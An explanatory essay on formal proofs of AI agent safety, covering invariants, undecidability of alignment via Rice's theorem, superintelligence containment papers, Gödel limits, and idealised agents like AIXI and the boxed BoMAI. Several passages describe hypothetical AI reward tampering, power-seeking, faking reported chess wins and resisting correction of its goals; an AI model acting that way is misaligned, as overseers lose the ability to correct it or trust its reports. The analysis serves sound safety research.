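# Formal proofs that AI agents are safe: general-purpose agents and restricted domains

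## What would a proof that an agent is safe have to show?

A formal safety proof for an AI agent is a mathematical argument that the agent, under stated conditions, will never do things its designers have ruled out. An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a delivery robot, or a language model with access to someone's email. In a proof, the agent is represented as a program or a policy, meaning a rule that determines which action follows each history of observations. The approach comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. Engineers have long applied it to circuits and device drivers. A prominent example is seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that has been mathematically checked against a formal specification. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial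 Intelligence* (2016), this check gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

Agents are a harder case, and how much harder depends on how general they are. Some agents work in a restricted domain, where someone has specified limits on the states, actions, time horizon or resources in advance. One example is a lift controller in a nine-storey building. A general-purpose agent has to act in open-ended environments on tasks that nobody fixed in advance, and theoretical models allow it to run any program.

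People who say that safety "can't be proved" may mean that no method works for every possible agent, that nobody has a proof for the agent in question, or that a proof exists but rests on assumptions about the world. The first claim is a theorem. Whether an arbitrary agent is safe is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in all cases. This doesn't rule out a proof for a particular agent, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an early advocate of proofs about AI, argued in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nobody can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether it multiplies numbers, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they pick designs they understand.

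### Agent, world model, specification

The claim that a safety proof establishes has a standard form: agent A, acting in world model W, satisfies specification S, given stated assumptions. In symbols the core of it is

W, A ⊨ S

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies". The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The specification is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes the older version of the same formula, in which engineers show that a model of a system satisfies a property, and add a description of the environment when the system interacts with its surroundings. For a device driver, that environment might be a model of the operating system. Engineers write it down so that their assumptions are in the open.

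In a toy case, W describes a cart that runs along a straight track towards a wall. The cart's state is two whole numbers, the distance d to the wall in cells and the speed v in cells per step. At each step the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, but never to below zero, and the cart then moves forward by the new speed. The agent A is the rule that picks the change of speed. The specification S is that d never falls below zero. The assumptions W relies on are that the brakes always take off a full unit of speed, the wall stays where it is, and the agent reads d and v correctly.

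"Satisfies" also has an exact meaning. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set. So the claim about the cart covers every execution that A and W can produce together, however unlikely.

A modeller who is unsure about the environment can let W include more behaviours than the real environment has. A proof over this larger set still covers the real behaviours, as long as W includes them all. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, report that this works well for device drivers and for the protocols that keep processor caches consistent. They doubt that it would work for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, because listing all the relevant variables may be impossible,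 and a model loose enough to cover everything would produce so many spurious failures that verification would be useless.

Specifications are also a problem. Even in ordinary engineering, they are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, according to *Sciduction* (2012). Seshia and his co-authors ask how to specify the part of a car's software that tells people from other objects. Nobody has a formal definition of what a person looks like to a camera. They recommend specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of that component, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This seems right, but it moves part of the difficulty into W, which now has to describe how often the camera makes mistakes and what kind.

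### Safety properties and invariants

The cart's specification is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Lamport introduced the term in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) to distinguish such properties from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise. S is a safety property if every execution that violates S reaches some finite point after which no continuation could satisfy S. A finite record is therefore enough to show that a violation has occurred, and when. No finite record can show that a liveness property has been violated, because the good thing could still happen later.

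A cart that never moves always satisfies S, so a machine can be proved safe and still be useless. To rule that out, the owner also needs a liveness property ("the cart eventually reaches the last cell before the wall") or a deadline. A deadline is itself a safety property, because a failure to arrive within 100 steps can be seen at step 100. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

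Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. A liveness proof usually relies on a quantity that keeps falling until the good state arrives and that cannot fall for ever. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so that it always holds. *Formal specification and verification* (Merz, 2019) explains that this is a proof by induction, which checks all the initial states and then every operation.

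The condition one cares about is often too weak to serve as its own invariant. Take d ≥ 0. A cart one cell from the wall at speed 5 satisfies it, and even with full braking the cart moves 4 cells in the next step and crashes. What has to be preserved is room to stop. Braking from speed v, the cart still covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 cells, which comes to v(v−1)/2. So let the invariant be

d ≥ v(v−1)/2

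and let the agent hold its speed or accelerate only if the inequality will still be true after the step. Otherwise it brakes. A cart that starts at rest in front of the wall satisfies the condition. When the agent holds or accelerates, its own rule preserves it. When the agent brakes from speed v, the new speed is v−1 and the new distance is d − (v−1), which is at least v(v−1)/2 − (v−1) = (v−1)(v−2)/2, and that is the same inequality for the new speed. A cart already at rest stays put. Since v(v−1)/2 is never negative, d is never negative either, and the proof is finished.

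Much of the labour in real verification goes into finding the stronger condition. Once somebody has it, checking it is routine.

### Verifiers, tests and estimates

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an agent meets a specification, given a world model. In the usual set-up, which Seshia et al. describe, it outputs yes or no. A no normally comes with a counterexample, which is an execution that ends in a violation of the specification. Some tools also attach a certificate to a yes.

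A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe agent, and complete if it approves every safe one. Suppose a verifier for the cart approves only agents that never exceed speed 1 and always brake when d is 0. It is sound but incomplete, because it rejects the agent above, which runs fast on open track and slows down in time. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds a third possible answer, "unknown". In the survey's terms, a sound method answers "holds" only when the property does hold, and a complete method never answers "unknown" and never reports a false violation. All the methods in the survey are sound, but only some are complete. This is a sensible priority, since rejecting a safe agent is less harmful than approving an unsafe one.

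The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply when agents change their own programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a certifier compares the current program with a proposed replacement. It is sound if everything it approves is a strict improvement, and complete if it approves every strict improvement. For sufficiently expressive agents, no certifier that always reaches an answer can be both.

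A verifier's soundness holds only for the mathematical model it checks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes neural networks that cause every sound verifier its authors knew of to give wrong results, by exploiting the difference between the theoretical network's full-precision arithmetic and the deployed network's arithmetic.

A test runs the agent on chosen cases, so 10,000 collision-free runs of the cart show only that those runs were collision-free. A statistical estimate goes further by treating the runs as a random sample. If each run has the same independent chance of a collision, then no collisions in 10,000 runs puts that chance below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound no longer applies if conditions in service differ from those in the sample. The induction, by contrast, covers every starting position and any number of steps. But tests have the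 great advantage of using the actual cart, so they can reveal that the rails are slippery even if nobody has modelled them.

A proof can also include probabilities. If a world model specifies failure rates for the cart's brakes, a theorem that the cart crashes with probability below one in a million in that model is still a deduction. The uncertainty is in the failure rates, which somebody has to measure. Guaranteed safe AI, a more recent family of proposals built on a world model, a specification and a verifier, aims for quantitative theorems like this.

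In a machine-checked proof, software has tested every inference against the rules of a fixed logic. Readers then have to trust the checker rather than the author's care. The checker can be small, and can itself be proved correct. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), the core of a prover called Milawa, running on a purpose-built system called Jitawa, will only prove true statements. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified C program of 200 lines, which a person can read in an afternoon. The verification itself relies on another prover, HOL4, so something must always be taken on trust.

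### What "provably friendly" was supposed to mean

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sought what he called Friendliness, an AI's lasting pursuit of goals that are good for people. This is a much broader requirement than any single safety property, such as a cart stopping. Friendliness also had to survive self-modification, in which the agent changes its own program or builds a successor.

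In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) proposed defining friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". The assurance would hold given the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designers described, with some allowance for hardware errors. The argument has the same form as the one about the cart, with program versions in place of positions on a track. If the first version satisfies the condition and every rewrite preserves it, every later version satisfies it too.

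The argument for requiring proof is that small risks accumulate with repetition. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagine an AI that has to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic one. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the AI's goals, the total risk over a million changes would be about 63 per cent, and a billion changes would make failure almost certain. The test result above, which shows only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, would give no reassurance over that many changes.

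Yudkowsky's model for avoiding this was the formal verification of processors. He wrote in September 2005 that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that machines can verify the whole proof when people choose the intermediate lemmas. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten because, in his words, "there are no independent sources of failure." He hoped that an AI able to reason at least as well as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in the same way.

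In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author objected that the proof might be wrong, that any real implementation would stray from the theory, and that a decent chance of imperfect safety beats a small chance of perfect safety. Yudkowsky replied underneath that the aim had always been to avoid a separate chance of failure at each modification, not to achieve perfection. He argued that over a billion modifications, any such chance adds up to near certainty. This is too strong, because a risk of one in a trillion per change adds up to only about 0.1 per cent over a billion changes. But testing could not establish a per-change risk that low, so a weaker form of his argument holds. Proof replaces many independent risks with a few shared ones, such as a fault in the checker or a badly chosen invariant, and a shared fault can spoil every step at once.

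Yudkowsky's 2005 message recognises that the invariant itself can be badly chosen. His example uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to maximise reward. Suppose somebody built a self-improving version and proved that it would always keep to the invariant "maximise the reward channel". The AI might change what "reward channel" refers to, from the green button its makers had in mind to a counter in its own memory. The counter would still fit the formal definition, so the theorem would be true but unhelpful. If "reward channel" kept its intended meaning, the outcome would not be much better, because the AI would reshape everything within its reach to keep the reward coming, with no regard for human lives.

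From this he drew four problems:

1. Find a class of invariants for which it is possible to prove that a self-improving optimiser stays within them.
2. Given such an invariant, devise an optimiser that proves that it follows it. The proof may be conditional, for instance on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.
3. Devise a framework and a formal verification protocol for translating a human intention into an invariant.
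4. Intend something good.

Even a full solution would not have proved that things turn out well. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, Goertzel (2010) quotes Yudkowsky's own correction that the proofs would concern what happens inside a processor, such as that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs and keeps doing so as it rewrites itself. The paper compares this to chess. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. *Research Priorities* similarly suggests verifying that a robot acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Goertzel distinguished "internally" friendly AI from "physically" friendly AI, and he worried about the distance between the two. For example, if aliens destroy every planet that produces a mind with an IQ above 1,000,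 even an AI that is perfectly friendly internally will doom its makers.

In the forum debates that followed, participants used "provably friendly" in three senses, which differ in who proves the system friendly and to whom. In the first, humans prove, without help from a superintelligence, that the system is or will be friendly. In the second, the system proves it to itself, possibly in terms no human could follow. This sense covers self-modification, because the system would confirm before any major edit to its source code that the edit will not make it unfriendly. Some participants thought this was the whole point of the proofs. In the third, the system proves to humans that it is friendly. That proof must be sound and must convince people because it is sound, so they have to be able to understand and verify it.

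A proof gives people grounds for trust only if they can check it. A proof that only the system can check is no more trustworthy than the system itself. A small independent checker helps, because it can confirm a proof far too long for anyone to read. Someone still has to read the theorem and judge whether it is the right one to prove, and the reward-channel example shows how easily that goes wrong.

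### What proof left open in cryptography

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Muehlhauser draws a warning from cryptographers, who had promoted "provable security" for decades. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an efficient attack on his encryption system would yield an efficient method of factoring large numbers. The system's security therefore rested on the assumption that factoring is hard, which remained unproven.

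Attackers also did things the security requirements had left out. Ron Rivest soon noticed that Rabin's system became much easier to break if an adversary could choose a message and trick the user into decrypting it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages that followed failed attacks. Others have recovered secrets from the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off, neither of which usually appears in a security proof.

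And sometimes the proof is wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof that it was secure. An error in the proof went unnoticed, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break.

Muehlhauser concluded that a proof raises confidence but can't provide certainty, because nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything they care about or that a complex proof contains no mistakes. He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" because people so often took it to mean a guarantee.

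Of the three weaknesses, machine checking deals fairly well with mistaken proofs, since a checker rejects errors like the faulty step in the signature scheme's proof. An assumption like the hardness of factoring can at least be stated as a hypothesis in the theorem, where readers can see it. But a checker cannot detect that the specification omits error messages.

Muehlhauser ended with a bolder claim, that a friendly AI with a proof of correctness might work and one without a proof definitely won't. The cryptographic cases support only the first half. The second half depends on the argument about a million rewrites, which is much weaker for an agent that does not rewrite itself.

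### Where the burden falls

The proof burden is everything that people must specify, model, assume and prove before a safety claim holds. It can be spread unevenly across Yudkowsky's four problems. For the cart, the class of invariants needs only school algebra, and describing an agent that obeys one takes a sentence. Translating the owner's intention into S is harder. The owner presumably wants nobody to get hurt, but S mentions only a wall. Even if all the algebra is correct, a cart that satisfies S can run down a person standing in front of it.

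The requirements for a proof conflict when the agent is general-purpose and improves itself. The invariants have to be simple enough to prove for every future version and, as Yudkowsky noted, rich enough to express whatever the translation of human intentions produces. An optimiser that proves its own good conduct also faces a logical difficulty about what a system can prove about successors as powerful as itself. Goertzel thought that preserving a goal would probably not be that hard if designers hard-wired a few parts of the system, but he offered this as a conjecture, without a proof. He suspected that the really hard part was a component that keeps judging outcomes in the spirit of the original goals as the world changes.

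Checking that the invariant matches the programmers' intentions is the translation problem again, and this step has the least mathematics to support it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do this check and hoped for "say, 90% probability", whereas he expected near-certainty for the transistors. If the link to human intentions holds with 90 per cent probability, the assurance as a whole cannot exceed 90 per cent, however good the proof about the code. Alpern and Schneider encountered a smaller version of the problem in 1985. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions of safety and liveness were correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. There is also no theorem about whether the programmers' intentions are good.

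The list does not include a world model. Yudkowsky could leave it out because his proofs were to cover only what happens inside the chip, an environment that is close to deterministic and that its designers have described. If a specification mentions people, roads or money, the proof must also cover the world outside the chip, and someone has to write down how those things behave.

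## Can one procedure decide whether any given agent is safe?

No single procedure can decide whether any given agent is safe. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies even when the world model is tiny and the specification is a single line, as with the cart, because the difficulty comes from the agent's program.

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. "Never drives the cart into the wall" is semantic because it depends only on which change of speed the agent picks after each history of observations. It is also non-trivial, because an agent that stays put has it and one that always accelerates doesn't. "Contains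 fewer than 100 instructions" is not semantic, and it can be decided by counting the instructions.

### From halting to crashing

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program P will ever finish when it runs on an input x. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every P and x. Suppose there were such an algorithm, called H. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "never halts". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about that run.

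Now suppose someone has a perfect verifier V for the cart, which reads any agent's program and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe". The owner of V could solve the halting problem like this:

1. Choose any program P and input x.
2. Write an agent for a cart that stands still some way from the wall. At each time step the agent simulates one more step of P running on x, using as much memory as it needs. While the simulation is unfinished, it leaves the speed at 0. Once the simulation finishes, it accelerates at every step.
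3. If P runs for ever on x, the cart never moves. If P halts, even after a trillion steps, the cart hits the wall soon afterwards. So the agent is safe exactly when P never halts on x.
4. Give the agent's text to V. The answer "safe" means that P never halts, and "unsafe" means that it does.

Writing the agent's text is mechanical, and V can check that text without anyone running the agent. V would therefore solve every case of the halting problem, which is impossible, so V cannot exist.

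Rice's general proof uses the same trick. It builds a program that first runs P on x and then behaves like some chosen program q. If P never halts on x, the new program never outputs anything, and if P does halt, the new program behaves like q. If q has the property and a program that never outputs anything lacks it, or vice versa, then a test for the property would also show whether P halts on x.

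It is easier to show that an agent is unsafe than that it is safe. If the cart is going to crash, a long enough simulation will show the crash, because a violation of a safety property always appears after finitely many steps. If the cart is safe, the simulation keeps running without ever showing that no crash is coming, and no algorithm can confirm safety in every such case.

### Containment and alignment

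In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm people. Their program HaltHarm takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then calls the routine HarmHumans. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem.

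From this, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* concludes that nobody can compute how to contain a superintelligence. But it counts a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks every action it can't verify as safe would prevent harm but fail this definition, because it would also block some harmless actions. The paper's title therefore claims more than the paper proves. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which also describes powerful AI as uncontainable, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

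The argument does have some force against general-purpose agents. HaltHarm is a single fixed program that takes other programs as input. It does harm when given a program that halts, but no algorithm can sort all its inputs into dangerous and harmless ones. The same limit applies to an agent that will run any program its user supplies. Its owner can't count on perfect screening of requests, and has to restrict what the agent can do regardless of the request.

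Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether any given machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem applies to properties of what a machine computes, not how it computes it. A program that takes a year to produce each reply hardly counts as intelligent, even if its replies match those of a fast one. A program might also write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless output. It computes the same function as a program that never touches the secret, but someone watching the memory could read the secret. Fox concludes that it remains an open question whether intelligence and containment are decidable.

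This point about Rice's theorem is fair, but it doesn't help a verifier much. As Fox also stresses, a property that the theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. The cart reduction doesn't rely on Rice's theorem, and it works even if the specification demands quick decisions, because the agent simulates only one step of P before each action.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same diagonal trick more directly in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that a judge already exists, a function that returns true or false for each output of an AI given its input, and ask whether an arbitrary AI will satisfy the judge on every input. They construct an AI for any supposed verifier that contains a copy of that verifier and runs it on the AI's own code. The AI gives a bad output on some input if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict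 is "misaligned".

Melo and colleagues draw almost the opposite practical lesson from Alfonseca's group. In the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they stress that the undecidability applies to an arbitrary AI. Starting from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, designers can build an unlimited number of AIs that have it too. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed this route because they thought formal verification suits restricted programs such as train schedulers and cannot help with a machine whose input is the state of the world and whose programming language is Turing-complete, meaning able to express any algorithm. But a Turing-complete language does not prevent verification, since the verified seL4 kernel is written in C, which is also Turing-complete. Having the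 state of the world as input is a more serious problem, but it concerns the world model and has little to do with computability theory.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the boldest reading of Rice's theorem, which implies that no verifier can decide a non-trivial alignment property for all Turing-complete systems. The paper infers an "Expressivity Invariant", which states that the safety of any system expressive enough to be a genuine AGI cannot be algorithmically certified. This doesn't follow, because the theorem applies to the whole class of such systems and not to each member. The paper partly takes the claim back by allowing that a checker can certify one fixed finite system at one instant, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question. Its further results on self-modifying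 agents need separate treatment.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty impossibility results and sort them by mechanism into deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. Rice's theorem, Gödel's theorems and the containment result all fall under deduction. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as not rigorously proven and its unexplainability as not proven at all. They conclude that the deductive results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is true of methods meant to cover every system, but an individual system can still have a complete guarantee within a model, as the proof about the cart shows. The person who posted the forum question *Searching for Impossibility Results or No-Go Theorems for provable safety* had read the survey and found many such results too general to be useful, because they don't tell a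 researcher which constrained systems can be verified.

### Safe agents without a proof

Rice's theorem is about algorithms that return verdicts. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, from 1931, are about proofs, and they add that a safe agent may have no proof of its safety in the system its designers are using. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that can be neither proved nor disproved in F. The second theorem is that F cannot prove its own consistency. (Gödel's original argument needed slightly more than consistency. As Raatikainen notes in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Rosser improved it in 1936.)

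The halting argument implies that some safe cart agent has no proof of safety in F. Suppose every safe cart agent had one. A procedure could then decide whether any given agent is safe by alternating between simulating the agent and checking all possible texts, in order of length, for a proof in F that it is safe. Eventually it would find either a crash or a proof. The proof could not be mistaken, because if the cart crashed at step 500, F could also prove this by working through the 500 steps, and would then be inconsistent. The procedure would therefore be a perfect verifier, which the halting argument shows is impossible.

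We can even write down such an agent. It goes through all possible proofs in F, one per time step, looking for a proof that 0 = 1. It leaves the cart at rest unless it finds one, in which case it accelerates the cart into the wall. If F is consistent, the search never succeeds and the cart never moves. But a proof in F that this cart is safe would amount to a proof in F that F is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

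This cart can be proved safe in a larger system. Anyone who trusts F believes that F is consistent, and can add that belief to F as a new axiom. The proof then takes a few lines. The enlarged system has its own example of a safe cart that it can't prove safe, and so does every later one. Gumbau Mezquita is therefore right that a verifier tied to one consistent system must miss some safe agents, but the theorem doesn't produce an agent whose safety no acceptable system can prove.

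It also does not show that the safety of a powerful AI will be among the unprovable statements. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) uses Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will display undecidable behaviour. Even if that is true, the undecidable questions about a system may be unrelated to what its owners want to know.

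### What the theorems leave open

"Undecidable" describes a question about infinitely many cases, so the term does not apply to whether a single agent is safe. For any particular agent, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. A proof would show which program is right.

A proof for one agent can be very short. For example, suppose an agent's whole program is "leave the speed as it is", and its cart starts at rest. The speed stays 0, so d never changes and the cart never hits the wall. Rice's theorem does not rule out this proof, and Fox makes the same point about deciding whether one particular function has a property.

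A sound verifier can be nearly as simple. It reads an agent's program and answers "safe" if the cart starts at rest and the program contains no instruction that could raise the speed. Otherwise it answers "don't know". Its author can add a second test for agents built around the stopping-distance invariant, and more tests after that. Each test lets the verifier decide more agents, but by Rice's theorem no finite collection of tests will decide them all.

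Such piecemeal work can achieve a lot. It has since settled part of the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as a warning. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, a very simple kind of program, that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting. No algorithm recognises busy beavers in general, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished the five-state case with a machine-checked proof. Its members combined partial tests, each of which settles only some machines, with individual proofs for the few that remained. The difficulty rises steeply with size, though, and some six-state machines encode hard problems in number theory.

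An agent can be highly expressive and still be easy to prove safe. The cart's driver can be any program at all, even one able to run every other program, if a few lines of code between the driver and the motor filter its proposed changes of speed. The filter accepts a change only if d ≥ v(v−1)/2 will still hold afterwards, and it brakes if the proposal fails this test or arrives late. The earlier induction still works because it never depended on how the driver makes its choices. One short proof therefore covers infinitely many agents, including some whose inner workings nobody could analyse, provided that the driver cannot rewrite the filter. The proof is easy because S requires so little, and a specification that covered everything people care about could not be reduced to one inequality.

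### Designing agents to be verified

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark advocate provably safe systems as the only path to controllable AI. Omohundro answers people who cite the halting problem by arguing that engineers can design their own software to be verifiable and needn't verify arbitrary software. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument with his example of multiplying chips. Suppose a component has to search for the solution to a puzzle, and nobody can predict how long the search will take. The designer shouldn't let safety depend on that prediction, but can add a time limit and a safe fallback, which give the component a provable bound on its running time. Melo and colleagues see their own undecidability result as support for this approach.

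The reply is a sufficient answer to Rice's theorem, but it only helps people who control the agent's design. It gives no way to check an agent that someone else built without verification in mind, or one that came from training and has no design in the usual sense.

Designers also choose only A, not W, which includes everything else the agent can reach. In an online exchange with Omohundro, one objector accepted that a program could carry a proof that it behaves exactly as intended, but asked how anyone would prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests.

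### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro also makes the stronger claim that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that holds for a system. The completeness theorem is compatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, though they seem to clash, because they concern different kinds of truth.

The completeness theorem states that any claim true in every structure that satisfies a list of first-order axioms can be proved from those axioms. First-order logic is the standard logic in which one can make statements about all objects of some kind, such as numbers or states, but not about all sets of them. So Omohundro is right if "holds for a system" means "holds in every structure that fits the written description". He is wrong in general if it means "holds in every run the system can really have", because the intended structure is only one of those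 that fit the description.

The cart that searches for a contradiction in F is safe if F is consistent, but F then contains no proof that the cart is safe. By the completeness theorem, there must be a structure that satisfies all the axioms of F and in which the cart crashes. That structure contains the ordinary time steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "non-standard" steps, and the crash happens at one of these. A real cart never reaches them. As Gumbau Mezquita explains, a first-order theory with an infinite model always has unintended models too, so adding more first-order axioms won't remove them all. Second-order logic, which can quantify over sets, can single out the ordinary whole numbers, but it has no complete proof system.

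For real runs, Omohundro's claim holds in several cases. If a safety claim covers a fixed number of steps, such as "no crash in the first million", writing out the possible runs proves it, provided that the model allows only finitely many at each step. If the system has finitely many states and the description lists them all, an exhaustive check is a proof, although it may be far too long to carry out. Some infinite domains also have axioms that settle every first-order question, as Alfred Tarski showed for the addition and multiplication of real numbers. Omohundro's claim also holds whenever the axioms are strong enough to prove an invariant that rules out the bad states, as in the original cart proof.

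Outside these cases, Omohundro can rely on his remark that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. This is a plausible judgement about engineering. Someone who builds an agent to be safe usually has a reason for thinking it is, and a good reason is the outline of a proof. The contradiction-hunting cart is an artificial example, and no manufacturer would build one.

Even where the completeness theorem applies, it guarantees only that a proof exists. No method can calculate in advance how long a proof might be for claims in general, because that would make the search for proofs finite and so solve the halting problem. The theorem also doesn't help with facts that the description leaves out. If the axioms for the cart don't say that the wall stays where it is, then some structure that satisfies them has a moving wall, and there is no proof that the cart will never hit it.

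## What has been proved about idealised agents with unlimited computing power?

Some of the strongest safety theorems concern agents that nobody could run, because the agents would need unlimited computing power. Many of them are variations on AIXI, the reward-maximiser in Yudkowsky's example of the button and the counter. Hutter introduced it in 2000. Roughly speaking, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It starts by giving more weight to environments with shorter programs, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. After a history h, it follows the policy π that maximises

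Σ w(ν | h) · V(ν, π, h)

The sum runs over all environments ν. The current weight of ν is w(ν | h), and V(ν, π, h) is π's expected reward in ν from then on.

Suppose one environment has a 10-bit program and another has a 13-bit program, so the first starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable as the second. At each step, the second assigns probability 1 to what AIXI observes, while the first assigns it probability one half. The two environments are equally probable after three steps, and after ten the second is 128 times as probable as the first. Updating the probabilities of all programs in this way is uncomputable, for much the same reason that the halting problem is.

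Unlimited computation makes an agent easier to reason about. An exact maximiser never picks an option that it scores below another, so we can prove that it won't take an action by showing that another action scores higher. This proof doesn't need a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave, which Rice's theorem rules out. Exact Bayesian updating also helps, because an agent that initially gives the true environment any weight will eventually predict the results of its own actions accurately.

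Accurate predictions don't guarantee good actions, because the agent learns only about what it tries. Researchers conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this is false for some choices of starting weights. An agent that starts out almost certain that anything new will ruin it may never try anything new, and so never learn otherwise. AIXI is also unsafe. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter agree with Yudkowsky that it would seek power to secure its reward.

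### Will the agent rewrite its own goals?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an idealised agent that is completely free to rewrite itself. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function assigns a number to each history, and the agent tries to make the total high.

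In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, 1. Suppose that each step's utility counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so the largest possible total is 10. Playing chess normally would earn 6, while a modified agent that no longer cared about chess would earn 1 as measured by the original utility function.

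The agent's choice depends on how it scores the future. A "hedonistic" agent uses the utility function it will have then, so it compares 10 with 6 and rewrites itself. An "ignorant" agent assumes that its current policy will continue even if it modifies itself. It expects 6 either way and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts what its successor would do and judges the result by its current utility function, so it compares 1 with 6 and keeps its goals.

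Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof is by induction, like the one for the cart. If the agent handed control to a successor that did worse after even one possible observation, its expected total utility would fall, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, while the new theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

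This is close to the lasting invariant that Yudkowsky wanted, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The agent must know exactly what each rewrite would do, and its observations can't depend on its rewrites, which rules out cases where a person notices a rewrite and reacts. The theorem still allows the agent to tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since that changes the input to the utility function and not the function itself. If the designers chose the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it.

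### A boxed agent that stops caring about the outside world

Cohen and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to seek power. Their agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, with no reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode, which is already fixed by the time anything it has said can affect the outside world. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase that reward.

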